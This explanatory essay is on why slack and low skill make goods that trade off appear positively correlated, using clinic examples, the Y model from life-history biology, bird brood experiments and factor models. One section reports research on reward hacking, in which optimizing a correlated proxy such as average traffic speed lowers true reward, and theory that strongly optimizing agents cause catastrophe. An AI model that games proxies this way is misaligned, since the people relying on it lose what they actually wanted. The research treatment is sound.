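# Why waste and incompetence lower many goods at once, and what that says about behaviour near the optimum

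## When does getting more of one good require giving up another?

A trade-off between two goods exists when a producer can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. A good is anything worth having more of, such as output, safety, speed, accuracy or offspring. Trade-offs arise because resources are limited. A nurse has only so many hours in a week, a plant catches only so much light, and whatever goes to one use is unavailable for others. Much theory in economics, engineering and evolutionary biology builds on this, and it suggests that goods competing for the same resource should move in opposite directions.

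In records of actual performance, hospitals, factories, athletes and AI systems that do badly on one thing often do badly on others too, even where getting more of one should mean getting less of another. This is largely because producers differ in how much they waste and how skilled they are. A badly run hospital gets little of anything out of its staff, so comparing it with a well-run one mainly shows the difference in how they are run and hardly shows any tradeoff between goods that may still exist.

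### A clinic with 100 hours

Suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a week for seeing patients and for follow-up care, which means ringing people after treatment, chasing test results and adjusting doses. The health authority that funds the clinic counts the time spent seeing patients, but nobody counts the follow-up. Seeing patients is therefore a *measured good*, one that someone scores, rewards or selects for, and follow-up is an *unmeasured good*, which matters but does not enter the score.

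The clinic spends m hours seeing patients and u hours on follow-up, counting only competent work, so an hour lost to a muddled booking system adds to neither. Then m + u is at most 100. The *feasible set* is every combination of goods that the available resources and technology could produce. Here it is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100), on a graph with m along the bottom and u up the side. The *frontier*, also called the Pareto frontier, is the set of points where no good can increase without another falling. Here it is the triangle's sloping edge, where m + u equals 100. *Slack* is the gap between what the clinic produces and what the frontier allows. The *mix* is how the clinic divides what it produces between m and u.

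A clinic that spends 20 hours with patients and 30 on follow-up gets only 50 hours of useful work out of its 100. It can increase both, to 30 and 40 hours or even to 40 and 60. A clinic with the same 100-hour limit that already spends 40 hours with patients and 60 on follow-up has reached that limit, so each extra hour with patients takes an hour away from follow-up.

The same reasoning applies to more than two goods and to curved frontiers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by any number of attributes that people care about and calls a state s feasible when C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that rises with every attribute. For the clinic, C is m + u − 100. The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users, with four goods (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being) whose squares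 can add up to no more than 100. That frontier is curved, so the amount of one good that must be given up to get more of another varies along it. Biologists use much the same picture. *Different but equal* describes physics and ecology as separating the possible combinations of traits from the impossible ones. Natural selection should carry a species towards the edge of what is possible, and the species faces a trade-off only once it gets there.

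### Waste, poor skill and a poor mix

The clinic loses some hours to waste, such as when staff wait for a free room or two people fill in the same form. Other hours go to the right job but produce less than they should. For example, a new nurse may need two hours for calls that an experienced colleague finishes in one. Both kinds of loss are slack, and reducing either lets the clinic have more of m, more of u, or some of each.

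A clinic with no slack can still have a poor mix of care. Let *true value* stand for what people want from the clinic, counting measured and unmeasured goods together. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of care makes the other more useful, so that true value is m multiplied by u. A clinic at (95, 5) has no slack, and its true value is 475. The clinic at (20, 30) loses half its hours but scores 600. The best attainable point is (50, 50), at 2,500. The first clinic can get there only by cutting its hours with patients almost in half, which the health authority would record as a collapse. The authority's count is a *proxy*, the score that someone optimizes in place of what people want. By the proxy, the clinic at (95, 5) is nearly five times as good as the one at (20, 30).

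The economist Michael Farrell drew a similar distinction in 1957 when he worked out how to measure the performance of businesses. In *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004) summarize technical efficiency as not wasting resources, and allocative efficiency as not misallocating them, given their relative prices. Slack is a failure of technical efficiency.

The classic argument that there is a lot of slack in practice is Leibenstein's (1966) *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*. He first collected estimates of what countries lose when monopolies and tariffs send resources to the wrong uses, and most came to well under 1 per cent of national product. Then he looked inside firms. Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years one had nearly double the labour productivity of the other, until new managers began to close the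 gap with the same workforce. Advisers sent by the International Labour Organization to factories in countries from Israel to Indonesia rearranged workshops and changed working methods without additional capital, and unit costs often fell by more than a quarter. In Israel, productivity in refrigerator assembly rose by 75 per cent. Skill also varied so widely that the best worker in a plant frequently produced four times as much as the worst.

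Leibenstein conceded that nobody had shown these cases to be representative, so they do not settle how common such waste is. Some also involved extra inputs or reallocations. Because the article attacked the assumption that firms minimize their costs, it set off what Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, calls a firestorm of criticism, led by the economist George Stigler. One real difficulty with the idea is that any estimate of slack depends on which goods are counted. If the clinic's staff spend ten of the fifty lost hours talking to each other, and value the talk, those hours produce a good that the account has left out, and the slack is forty hours. Still, a great many goods would have to be missing from the list to explain why a neighbour produces twice as much.

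People often disagree about whether a change reduces slack or shifts the mix. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) open *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, which would mean less slack. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of what the tests cover, which would shift the mix. In the version of the model where the burden of working depends only on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, higher pay for one task always draws some attention away from the others. A flat wage can then be best, even when a good measure of performance is available.

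### Correlation and constraint

Suppose three clinics each have 100 hours available for seeing patients and doing follow-up. The first spends 20 hours seeing patients and 30 on follow-up, the second 30 and 40, and the third 40 and 55. Across the clinics, the two are almost perfectly correlated. A straight line fitted to these points predicts about 79 hours of follow-up for a clinic that spends 60 hours seeing patients, but that would take 139 hours in total. With only 100 hours, that clinic could do at most 40 hours of follow-up, less than the third clinic does now.

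The line fairly describes the three observed clinics, but a trade-off is a constraint on everything that could happen, including points nobody has yet observed. All three clinics satisfy m + u ≤ 100, and none is at the limit. Their positive correlation means that they differ more in slack than in mix, and it doesn't change the constraint.

A negative correlation between two goods doesn't prove that there is a trade-off, either. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, cites oak trees in which growth and reproduction were negatively correlated because the weather affected both, not because wood and acorns competed for the same material. According to the study, establishing a trade-off requires identifying the constraint and showing how it forces a choice. That is easy for the clinic, where the constraint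 is the staff rota, but it can be much harder for an organism or an AI system.

### Three correlations that are easy to confuse

The claim that two goods go together can be about different producers, one producer over time, or the options open to a single decision-maker. People often confuse these claims, but two goods can be positively related in one of these senses and negatively related in another.

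The comparison of three clinics was a correlation across agents at one time. A well-studied equivalent in psychology is the relation between speed and accuracy. People who answer test questions faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate when they hurry. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, treat this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where an association across a population reverses within its subgroups or individuals. They also repeat a hypothetical example about coffee. Coffee might make everyone who drinks it more neurotic, while the heaviest drinkers are still the calmest people, because calm people worry less about its effects.

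A single experiment can show both a trade-off between two goods and a positive correlation between them across people. In *On dueling multi-act arithmetic*, people did sums either alone or in a contest. The contest made them faster but slightly less accurate, which is the expected trade-off. But among the people in the contest, the slower ones made more errors, with a correlation between response time and error rate of 0.43 on easy problems and 0.25 on hard ones. Among people working alone, the correlation was close to zero, so even the correlation across people depends on the conditions.

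A correlation across agents comes from differences between them. For example, if two goods draw on a shared total, the sign of their correlation depends on how much the total varies between agents compared with how much its division varies.

The correlation between two goods as one agent improves depends on what is driving the change and how much slack is left. Leibenstein reports that the owners of a Swedish steelworks at Horndal put in no new capital and kept maintenance to a minimum, yet output per hour of work rose by 2 per cent a year because there was slack to use up. Suppose the clinic improves in the same way, from (20, 30) to (30, 45) to (40, 60). The health authority then starts paying by the hour of patients seen, and the clinic moves to (60, 40) and then (80, 20). The correlation is exactly 1 over the first three points, which show no sign of the later trade-off, but about −0.4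 over all five.

The remaining correlation is across the options open to one agent at one moment. The clinic's manager has thousands of possible weekly timetables to choose from. Among ordinary ones, those with more hours for patients may well have more hours for follow-up too, because some timetables are better designed. But an optimizer told to maximize m looks for the timetable with the highest m it can find, so its search leads away from the ordinary timetables that produced the correlation.

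Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build a formal definition of reward hacking on this point in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and call a score a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The true aim is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with lower total commuting time. When the researchers optimized average speed directly, the correlation broke down and commuting times got worse than before. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*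 (2026) uses the same definition. With a correlation like this, we need to ask how widely the options vary and how hard the system searches among them, and we can't learn either from comparing clinics or from one clinic's history.

### Far from the frontier and close to it

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put *Goodhart's law* more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

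The law as stated has no term for how hard someone optimizes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which applies the law to tests of AI systems, holds that a test is valid only as long as its scores go along with the ability it was meant to detect. How long that lasts must depend partly on how hard someone optimizes the score. *Weak optimization* is search that stops well short of the highest attainable proxy score, and *strong optimization* is search that comes close to it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give theoretical conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe but an extremely capable agent with the same imperfect objective causes a catastrophe. Under those conditions, watching only the less capable agents would not reveal the problem.

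Most observed producers are far from their limits, so most known correlations between goods come from them. Can we infer anything from these correlations about behaviour near those limits?

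## Why does a shared budget make competing goods rise and fall together?

Whether past correlations predict behaviour near the limits depends on what caused them. Evolutionary biologists have studied one cause closely because its effects seemed to contradict life-history theory, a central theory of their field. The theory deals with how organisms divide their resources among growth, breeding and staying alive. A bird that uses more energy to feed its chicks has less for itself, so the birds that breed most in one year should be the most likely to die before the next. Without some such trade-off, selection would produce organisms that do everything well at once, which *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade-offs* calls "Darwinian demons", a term from an older paper. But when biologists compared birds of one species, they often found no such trade-off, or found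 that the birds with the most eggs also survived best.

In *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986), Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained how individuals can face a trade-off that doesn't show up when they are compared with each other. They likened animals to families buying houses and cars. A family that puts more of its income into a house has less to spend on a car. But families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars too, because families differ more in income than in how they divide it.

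### The model

Let A be the resources that an individual acquires, such as food. It puts a fraction B into reproduction and the rest into survival, so

R = AB and S = A(1 − B).

R and S always add up to A, so an individual can raise one without lowering the other only by acquiring more. Biologists call this the Y model, after the shape of a stream that splits in two.

Now take a population in which A has mean a and B has mean b. Suppose that A and B are independent, meaning that knowing one is no help in guessing the other. The covariance of R and S, which has the same sign as their correlation, is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Their product is A² × B(1 − B), and because A and B are independent, the two factors can be averaged separately. The mean of A² is a² + Var(A), and the mean of B(1 − B) is b(1 − b) − Var(B). The product of the means of R and S is a²b(1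 − b). Multiplying out and subtracting leaves

cov(R, S) = b(1 − b)Var(A) − a²Var(B) − Var(A)Var(B).

The first term comes from differences in budget. An individual with a larger budget can put more into both uses, which raises R and S together. This effect is strongest when b is one half, because under a lopsided split one use gets so little that a bigger budget hardly changes it. The second term comes from differences in how individuals divide their budgets. An individual that favours reproduction has more R and less S than average, and a given difference in shares moves more resources when budgets are large, which is why the term includes a². The last term is usually small and arises because budgets vary around their mean, and shifting a tenth of a large budget moves more resources than shifting a tenth of a small one.

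Rearranging the formula shows that R and S correlate positively when

Var(A) / (a² + Var(A)) > Var(B) / (b(1 − b)).

Both sides lie between 0 and 1. The left side measures how unequal the budgets are, and the right side measures how much individuals differ in how they split them. The right side would reach 1 only if every individual put everything into one use or the other.

### Two groups of clinics

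For the clinics described earlier, A is the number of usable hours out of the 100 that each clinic pays for, B is the share of those hours spent seeing patients, R is the hours spent with patients, and S is the hours of follow-up. Suppose one group of clinics wastes a lot of time and another wastes little.

| | Wasteful clinics | Well-run clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Usable hours: mean (standard deviation) | 60 (15) | 90 (5) |
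| Share spent seeing patients: mean (standard deviation) | 0.5 (0.1) | 0.5 (0.1) |
| b(1 − b)Var(A) | +56.25 | +6.25 |
| −a²Var(B) | −36 | −81 |
| −Var(A)Var(B) | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance of R and S | +18 | −75 |
| Correlation of R and S | +0.19 | −0.86 |

Managers in both groups divide their time in the same way, and no clinic can have more than 100 usable hours. The groups differ only in how much time they waste and how much that waste varies between clinics, yet this turns a weak positive correlation into a strong negative one. With this spread of shares, the correlation is positive only if the standard deviation of usable hours is more than about 20 per cent of the mean, which is about 12 hours for a group averaging 60 and about 18 for a group averaging 90.

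Biologists often simplify the model's condition to say that trade-offs appear when allocation varies more than acquisition. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection*, a review of livestock and laboratory animals, states it this way. Taken literally, this version gives the wrong answer for the well-run clinics. Their usable hours have a variance of 25 and their shares have a variance of 0.01, so acquisition varies 2,500 times as much as allocation, yet the correlation is −0.86. Hours and shares are in different units, so each variance has to be scaled before the two can be compared, as in the condition above.

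### Measuring the budget

Biologists have tested the model surprisingly little, given how often they cite it. Brown (2003) remarked on this in *Offspring Size-Number Trade-Offs in Scorpions*, and King, Roff and Fairbairn (2011) still had the same complaint in *Trade-off acquisition and allocation in Gryllus firmus*.

Brown used 30 datasets from ten species of scorpion, some of them with several populations or years. A scorpion mother can have many small young or a few large ones, so he adapted the model to the size and number of offspring. For each dataset, he calculated the correlation between size and number, and the ratio of the variance in how mothers split their investment to the variance in how much they invested. The higher the ratio, the more negative the correlation, as the model predicts. The pattern also held within one species, *Centruroides vittatus*, and did not depend on how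 he measured offspring size or whether he adjusted for the mother's size.

This is good evidence that the sign of the correlation depends on the variances, but weaker evidence about the cause. If a mother's investment is defined as the total mass of her litter, it is calculated from offspring size and number. Both then appear on each side of the comparison, so some of the agreement follows from the arithmetic.

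A better test measures the budget separately. Burying beetles raise their young on the bodies of small animals such as mice, so a researcher can weigh the food before the family eats it. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages* reports no significant relationship between the number and size of larvae when the analysis left out how much food each female had acquired (p = 0.20). When the analysis included it, females with more larvae had smaller ones. The model predicts this result if differences in food had been hiding the trade-off.

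The beetles showed the trade-off on small carcasses but not on large ones. Perhaps a large carcass holds more food than the brood can eat, so food no longer limits the larvae and there is little to trade off. The Y model cannot account for this because it assumes that individuals use everything they acquire.

Knops and Koenig (2012), in *Sex Allocation in California Oaks*, studied three tree species whose yearly growth depended mainly on water and soil. More productive trees put more material into reproduction, but it remained a constant fraction of their growth. In the model's terms, A varied a lot while B hardly changed, so reproduction rose and fell with the budget. Male and female reproduction were also negatively correlated in these trees. Knops and Koenig concluded that this was because the trees put more into female reproduction overall and female reproduction rose with productivity,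 not because of a trade-off.

### When budgets are inherited or affect the split

The model takes the two variances as given, but the geneticist David Houle gave a reason in 1991 to expect the variance in acquisition to be large. He argued that almost anything about an animal can affect how much food it gets, including its eyesight, its digestion and its resistance to disease. Far fewer genes should affect how it divides food between any two particular uses. Mutations therefore have more ways to change the budget than to change the split. *Consequences of Hierarchical Allocation for the Evolution of Life-History Traits* (Worley, Houle and Barrett, 2003) built on this argument with simulations in which individuals inherit their tendencies to divide resources.

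In Worley and colleagues' model, an organism divides its resources in stages. A plant might first split them between growth and reproduction, then split the reproductive share between male and female organs. If plants differ a lot in the first split and little in the second, those that put more into reproduction have more of both male and female organs, so the two correlate positively even though they compete for the same resources. When selection acted on this variation and the first split varied more than the second, the early generations did not respond as the trade-off would suggest, and some traits evolved in the opposite direction.

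They also simulated a breeder who selects for a single trait. This selection exposed the hidden trade-off when the two splits varied by similar amounts, and they call it a powerful but not foolproof test. Improvement in both traits over several generations does not rule out a trade-off between them, which is rather discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about limits from early progress.

Differences in budget need not be inherited, either. Studies of wild birds have usually found that selection appears to favour larger clutches, but clutches do not keep growing. One explanation, given in *Clutch Size* (Godfray, Partridge and Harvey, 1991), is that well-fed birds both lay more eggs and leave more descendants. Their offspring do not inherit being well fed, so the correlation persists but clutch size does not evolve.

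The assumption that A and B are independent is harder to defend. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection* calls it too restrictive for the variety of strategies that animals use. A well-fed animal may well spend a larger share of its food on breeding than a starving one.

The covariance between two goods can be negative if the budget and the share given to each good are dependent. Suppose three clinics have 40, 60 and 80 usable hours and give 8, 7 and 6 of them to follow-up and the rest to patients. The better-run clinics devote a larger share to patients, perhaps because a competent manager is also better at responding to what the health authority counts. With these clinics' means and variances, the formula gives a covariance of about +20, but the actual covariance is −14 and the correlation is exactly −1. The budgets differ by a factor of two while the shares given to patients run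 only from 0.80 to 0.93, so someone who applied the model without checking for dependence would confidently but wrongly predict a positive correlation.

### Comparing birds and changing their broods

If differences in budget hide a trade-off, an experiment that holds the budget fixed should reveal it. For example, a researcher can add two chicks to the nest of a bird that laid eight eggs. The bird then has more chicks to feed, but its territory, health and skill at finding food haven't changed. These may differ between birds that chose to lay eight eggs and birds that chose to lay ten, so comparing those birds might not reveal the trade-off.

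In the 1940s David Lack proposed that a bird lays the number of eggs from which it can raise the most young. Ornithologists began these experiments to test his idea, by adding or removing a few eggs. The best-known work comes from Wytham Wood near Oxford, where great tits nest in boxes. A textbook summary from McGraw Hill covers 22 years of records from 4,489 nests there, 603 of them with altered broods. The average clutch was eight eggs, but the nests with the most surviving young had twelve. So why didn't the other birds lay twelve?

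Perrins and Moss also found, in their 1975 paper on the reproductive rates of great tits, that clutches above the most common size produced more surviving young. They proposed that each bird matches its effort to its own ability or to the quality of its territory. A bird with a large clutch then does well because it can raise that many young, but the same number of eggs would be too many for its neighbour.

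Perrins and McCleery (1989), in *Laying Dates and Clutch Size in the Great Tit*, show how far comparing different birds can mislead. Great tits lay about one egg a day and feed their chicks on caterpillars that are plentiful for only two or three weeks, so an extra egg makes the whole brood a day late. Across many birds, a day's delay reduced the number of surviving young by about 3.6 per cent, while an extra chick in a brood of ten adds much more than that. On these figures, nearly every bird should lay another egg. Perrins and McCleery concluded that the calculation wrongly assumes that a bird that laid nine eggs would have done as well with ten as the birds that did lay ten. For any one bird, the curve relating brood size to survival must bend down much more sharply than the curve drawn through different birds.

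Not everyone accepted this. Boyce and Perrins suggested that large clutches do well in good years and badly in bad ones, which would favour smaller clutches over the long run even if individuals did not differ. Godfray and colleagues also describe how two groups used different statistical methods to analyse the same great tit data and disagreed about whether birds fit their clutches to their own abilities. On trade-offs more generally, they report that studies that altered broods usually found them, while studies that only observed generally did not.

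Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) quantified that pattern in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*. From 46 papers on 30 species of wild birds, they collected 78 estimates of how the number of offspring a bird raises relates to its chance of surviving to the following year. Researchers had altered the brood for 58 of these estimates and left it alone for the other 20. For each estimate, Winder and colleagues calculated how the odds of survival changed with brood size, which they expressed as a proportion of the species average.

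In experiments that altered brood size, an increase of one average clutch changed a parent's log odds of survival by −0.27 (95 per cent interval −0.50 to −0.04). Among birds left alone, the same difference in clutch size was associated with a change of +0.39 (0.06 to 0.71). If a parent has an even chance of surviving the year, doubling its brood would lower that chance to about 43 per cent, while birds that naturally lay twice as many eggs would have a chance of about 60 per cent. The two effects differ significantly (p = 0.0005).

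The *Author Response* to reviewers describes the opposite signs as the major finding and presents them as quantitative support for van Noordwijk and de Jong, though the paper's title makes this sound like a refutation of trade-offs. Reading the result as support seems right, because the experiments found a cost and the natural comparison gave the reverse.

Yet adding two chicks to a brood of eight would lower a parent's chance of survival only from 50 to about 48 per cent. Winder and colleagues used the estimate for a single extra egg, a change of −0.05 in the log odds of survival, to project the lifetimes of hypothetical populations that raised between one and five extra chicks every year. In species with realistic combinations of clutch size and survival, the extra chicks left lifetime reproductive output roughly level or slightly higher. They infer that, within a species, the lower survival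 hardly affects fitness until something pushes a bird past its normal range. Consistent with this, an enlarged brood did the most harm in species that naturally lay few eggs, where one more chick can double the parents' work.

The projection depends on an uncertain estimate. When Winder and colleagues used −0.15 instead of −0.05, raising more chicks reduced lifetime output in almost every case, and −0.15 is roughly the lower end of their confidence interval. The data are therefore consistent with either negligible harm to the parents or enough harm to matter. Most of the experiments also lasted only one season. In one study of jackdaws, researchers enlarged the broods of the same parents year after year, and survival fell, but the study had no comparison group with only one enlarged brood. The projection also leaves out harm to the chicks, which may be poorly fed in a crowded nest.

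The natural comparison also has problems. Researchers had altered broods in 28 species, but Winder and colleagues could find observational data for only ten of those, plus six close relatives. They also point out that birds may lay fewer eggs in the last year of their lives, in which case failing health would cause both small clutches and early deaths.

Changing brood size is also an imperfect test, because it leaves out the resources used to make eggs and because parents may react to more than the number of chicks. *Trade-offs in avian parental care* (McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues, 2026) combined 313 estimates from 62 experiments on 31 species. Parents worked harder when researchers added chicks, and cut back by more when researchers removed them. Parents that can work harder for a larger brood were not at their physical limit before, even if the extra effort draws on their own reserves.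 But McKinnon and colleagues warn that a change in brood size may also alter how parents perceive the risk from predators. A parent might take a missing chick as a sign of a predator, in which case its response would be poor evidence of how it divides its energy.

Some results fit neither the trade-off nor the explanation for its absence. *Examining the genetic and phenotypic correlation between survival and fecundity* used long-term breeding records and a family tree for a closed population of house sparrows to separate inherited differences between birds from lasting differences in their circumstances. It detected no link, positive or negative, between breeding and survival for either kind of difference. A reviewer of the paper by Winder and colleagues listed other cases, including guppies, killifish and an experiment on fruit flies, in which researchers looked for a trade-off between breeding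 and lifespan or ageing and did not find one.

### What "quality" explains

Ornithologists say that a bird that both breeds and survives well is of high quality. Winder and colleagues define quality as a combination of traits that gives an individual higher fitness, and fitness largely consists of breeding and surviving. Used this way, "quality" only renames the positive correlation between breeding and survival. This usage also makes the theory very hard to refute, because ornithologists can explain a positive correlation by differences in quality, a negative one by a trade-off, and a zero correlation, as in the sparrows, by the two effects cancelling out.

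The Y model avoids this problem only if researchers measure the budget independently of the results, as they can with a beetle's carcass or a clinic's rota. They can't do this for most animals, and *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection* notes that researchers usually infer both acquisition and allocation from a few physical measurements.

Even then, the two uses need a common unit. The formula works for the clinics because hours with patients and hours of follow-up add up to usable hours, whereas eggs and years of life have no meaningful sum. If every clinic made the same number of follow-up calls per hour, recording calls instead of hours would leave the correlation with patient hours unchanged. But it would make the total and the shares meaningless, so nobody could check the model's condition. If one clinic makes twice as many calls per hour as another, the two differ in skill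 as well as budget. Lack of skill can also damage goods that share no budget, which the Y model does not cover.

### When every hour goes to use

Suppose all the clinics eliminate their waste. Each now has 100 usable hours, so Var(A) is zero and the first and last terms of the formula vanish. The covariance is −a²Var(B), and the correlation is exactly −1 because every clinic is on the frontier. The trade-off is just as strict if they all choose the same point on the frontier, but then nothing varies, so there is no correlation to observe.

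The positive correlation disappears somewhat before that point. If a group of clinics averages *a* usable hours out of 100, the variance of those hours is at most *a*(100 − *a*), so the left side of the model's condition is at most 1 − *a*/100. The right side is 0.04 for the spread of shares used above. Once the average passes 96 hours, therefore, no pattern of waste can make the correlation positive, as long as the share and the hours are independent.

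Two kinds of positive correlation remain even when nothing is wasted. The first comes from differences in budget size. A clinic with 200 staff hours can do more of everything than a clinic with 50, even if neither wastes any time. Dividing each clinic's output by its paid hours removes this correlation. We can't make the same correction for birds, since a bird on a poor territory may be using all that it has.

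The other comes from goods that weren't counted. Worley and colleagues held total resources constant when they simulated natural selection, and two traits could still correlate positively because organisms differed in how much they gave to a third. Suppose the clinics also teach students, which takes 40 of the 100 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 15. That leaves an average of 60 hours for patients and follow-up, with the same standard deviation. If the clinics split those hours as before, the covariance between patient hours and follow-up hours is +18 and the correlation is +0.19, the same as in the wasteful group, even though these clinics waste no time.

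Teaching gets less time when patients and follow-up get more, and its correlation with each of them is about −0.77. When three uses share a fixed total, at least one pair must correlate negatively if the amounts vary. A researcher who recorded only patients and follow-up could not tell these clinics from the wasteful ones. In the wasteful clinics, a manager could find more time for both by fixing the booking system, but here the time would have to come from teaching.

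## Why do mistakes and low skill harm goods that do not share a budget?

Suppose a health authority pays separately for a clinic's nurses to see patients and for its pharmacist to check prescriptions. An hour saved on one job can't go to the other, so the shared-budget formula doesn't predict a correlation between how well the two jobs are done. Yet a clinic that does one badly may well do the other badly too, because the same manager hires and trains the staff for both jobs, the nurses and pharmacist rely on the same patient records, and one badly chosen procedure can get in the way of both.

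### General competence

Perhaps some clinics are simply better run than others, and this affects everything they do. A *one-factor model* expresses this idea. Let q be a clinic's skill, and let X₁ and X₂ be its output of two goods, with all three rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then

X₁ = λ₁q + e₁ and X₂ = λ₂q + e₂.

λ is the good's *loading*, which equals its correlation with skill. e₁ and e₂ are noise, which includes luck and anything else that affects only one of the goods, and they are independent of skill and of each other. When we multiply X₁ by X₂ and average, every term averages to zero except λ₁λ₂q², which averages to λ₁λ₂ because q² has mean 1. So the correlation between the two goods is the product of their loadings, λ₁λ₂.

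With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the correlation is 0.48. If the loadings are both 0.3, it is only 0.09, so a general skill can exist and still be hard to see in any one pair of goods. Loadings vary a lot in practice. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* fitted one factor to the genetic influences on 12 mental tests and found loadings from 0.26 for reaction time to 0.92 for verbal and numerical reasoning. Multiplying those two loadings gives a predicted genetic correlation of about 0.24 between the tests.

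Some hospitals seem to be more competent in general. *Multidimensional performance assessment of public sector organisations using dominance criteria* compared hospitals on four measures of hip surgery. Hospitals whose patients were in better health afterwards also tended to have shorter stays (a correlation of −0.34), fewer waits of over 18 weeks (−0.31) and fewer emergency readmissions (−0.49). Among individual patients, the same correlations were only −0.13, −0.02 and −0.07, which suggests that the cause lies mostly in the hospitals.

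A single skill does not explain these figures very well, though. If one factor caused all the correlations, we could split the four measures into two pairs, multiply the two correlations, and get the product of all four loadings whichever way we paired them. Here the three pairings give about −0.13, −0.05 and −0.01. Some of this spread may be chance, since two of the six correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. One of them, at 0.03, was between length of stay and readmissions. Perhaps hospitals that send patients home early readmit more of them, which would offset the effect of competence.

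Other studies of hospitals disagree about how much general competence matters. In *Impact of quality strategies on hospital outputs*, auditors assessed 89 hospitals, every pair of output measures was positively correlated, and one factor explained more than half of the variation. But *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* found an average correlation of only 0.17 between measures of inpatient mortality and 0.05 between measures of patient safety. If general skill affected all the safety measures equally, it would explain 5 per cent of the variation in each. Deaths and accidents are rare enough for chance to have a large effect on the counts. The American study adjusted for features of the health system as well as patients' characteristics, which may have removed some real differences in competence. *Correlations among risk‐standardized mortality rates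 and among risk‐standardized readmission rates within hospitals* describes a similar disagreement in earlier research, where death rates for one kind of surgery sometimes predicted those for others, but death rates for different medical conditions were hardly related.

If no clinic made mistakes, the correlation would weaken but not disappear. Carefulness, which is part of general skill, would no longer differ between clinics, but other parts would, such as knowing a faster method or having more able staff. Suppose carefulness and the rest each account for half the variance of q in the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. If carefulness stops varying and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.48 to about 0.32. The remaining differences in skill act like differences in budget size, because they show which clinics can do more but not what any one clinic would have to give up.

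### A common factor without a common cause

Psychologists have argued about how to interpret common factors for more than a century. In a one-factor model, test 1's correlations with the other tests are a fixed multiple of test 2's, because only the loadings of tests 1 and 2 differ. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found that pupils' scores came close to this pattern, and he took this as evidence that a single general ability affects scores on all the tests.

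Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, reproduced the pattern with dice. Each of his ten imaginary tests was the total of a set of dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none towards more than five. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. For example, two tests of 20 and 21 dice with five in common have a correlation of 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's check for a general factor. A perfect result would be 1, and theirs averaged 1.04. Thomson reckoned that even a thousand boys would not have been enough to tell his dice from a set that did contain a general factor.

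Spearman complained that Thomson had arranged the dice in advance. Thomson agreed, but replied that the check would still wrongly accept his arrangement and many others. He thought the mathematics left open whether general ability exists.

Thomson later proposed that the mind consists of many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. If two tests use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂), as in a one-factor model with loadings √p₁ and √p₂. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson had only cut Spearman's factor into parts. This is a good objection to the theory of bonds, but a weaker one to his dice of 1916, since every die was irrelevant to at least half of the tests.

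Hospitals could easily resemble the dice. Surgery and maternity might share anaesthetists, maternity and the medical wards might share a laboratory, and the medical wards and surgery might share a pharmacy. The results of every pair of departments would then correlate, but no single thing would affect all three. A new chief executive who wanted to raise "general competence" would have to fix the anaesthetics, the laboratory and the pharmacy separately. Any set of correlated scores, including athletes' results in different events and AI systems' scores on different benchmarks, might likewise have no single common cause.

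### One step on which everything depends

Two goods can also fail together because both depend on the same step. Suppose the clinic's nurses and pharmacist can do nothing on days when the patient records are unavailable, which happens with probability f. On other days the nurses see X patients and the pharmacist checks Y prescriptions, where X and Y are independent and have means μ₁ and μ₂. Let Z be 1 on days when the records are available and 0 otherwise, so the actual outputs are ZX and ZY.

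The mean of the product of ZX and ZY is (1 − f)μ₁μ₂, because the product is zero on every failed day. The product of their means is (1 − f)²μ₁μ₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives

cov(ZX, ZY) = f(1 − f)μ₁μ₂,

which is positive whenever the records sometimes fail and sometimes work. Nothing else in the example connects the nurses to the pharmacist.

If X and Y each have a standard deviation of 20 per cent of their mean, the correlation is f/(f + 0.04). It is 0.71 when the records fail on one day in ten, 0.20 for one day in a hundred, and 0.02 for one day in a thousand. Yearly totals have the same correlations if the days are independent, because the covariance and the variances grow at the same rate as days are added. If some clinics have less reliable records than others, comparing clinics adds further positive covariance.

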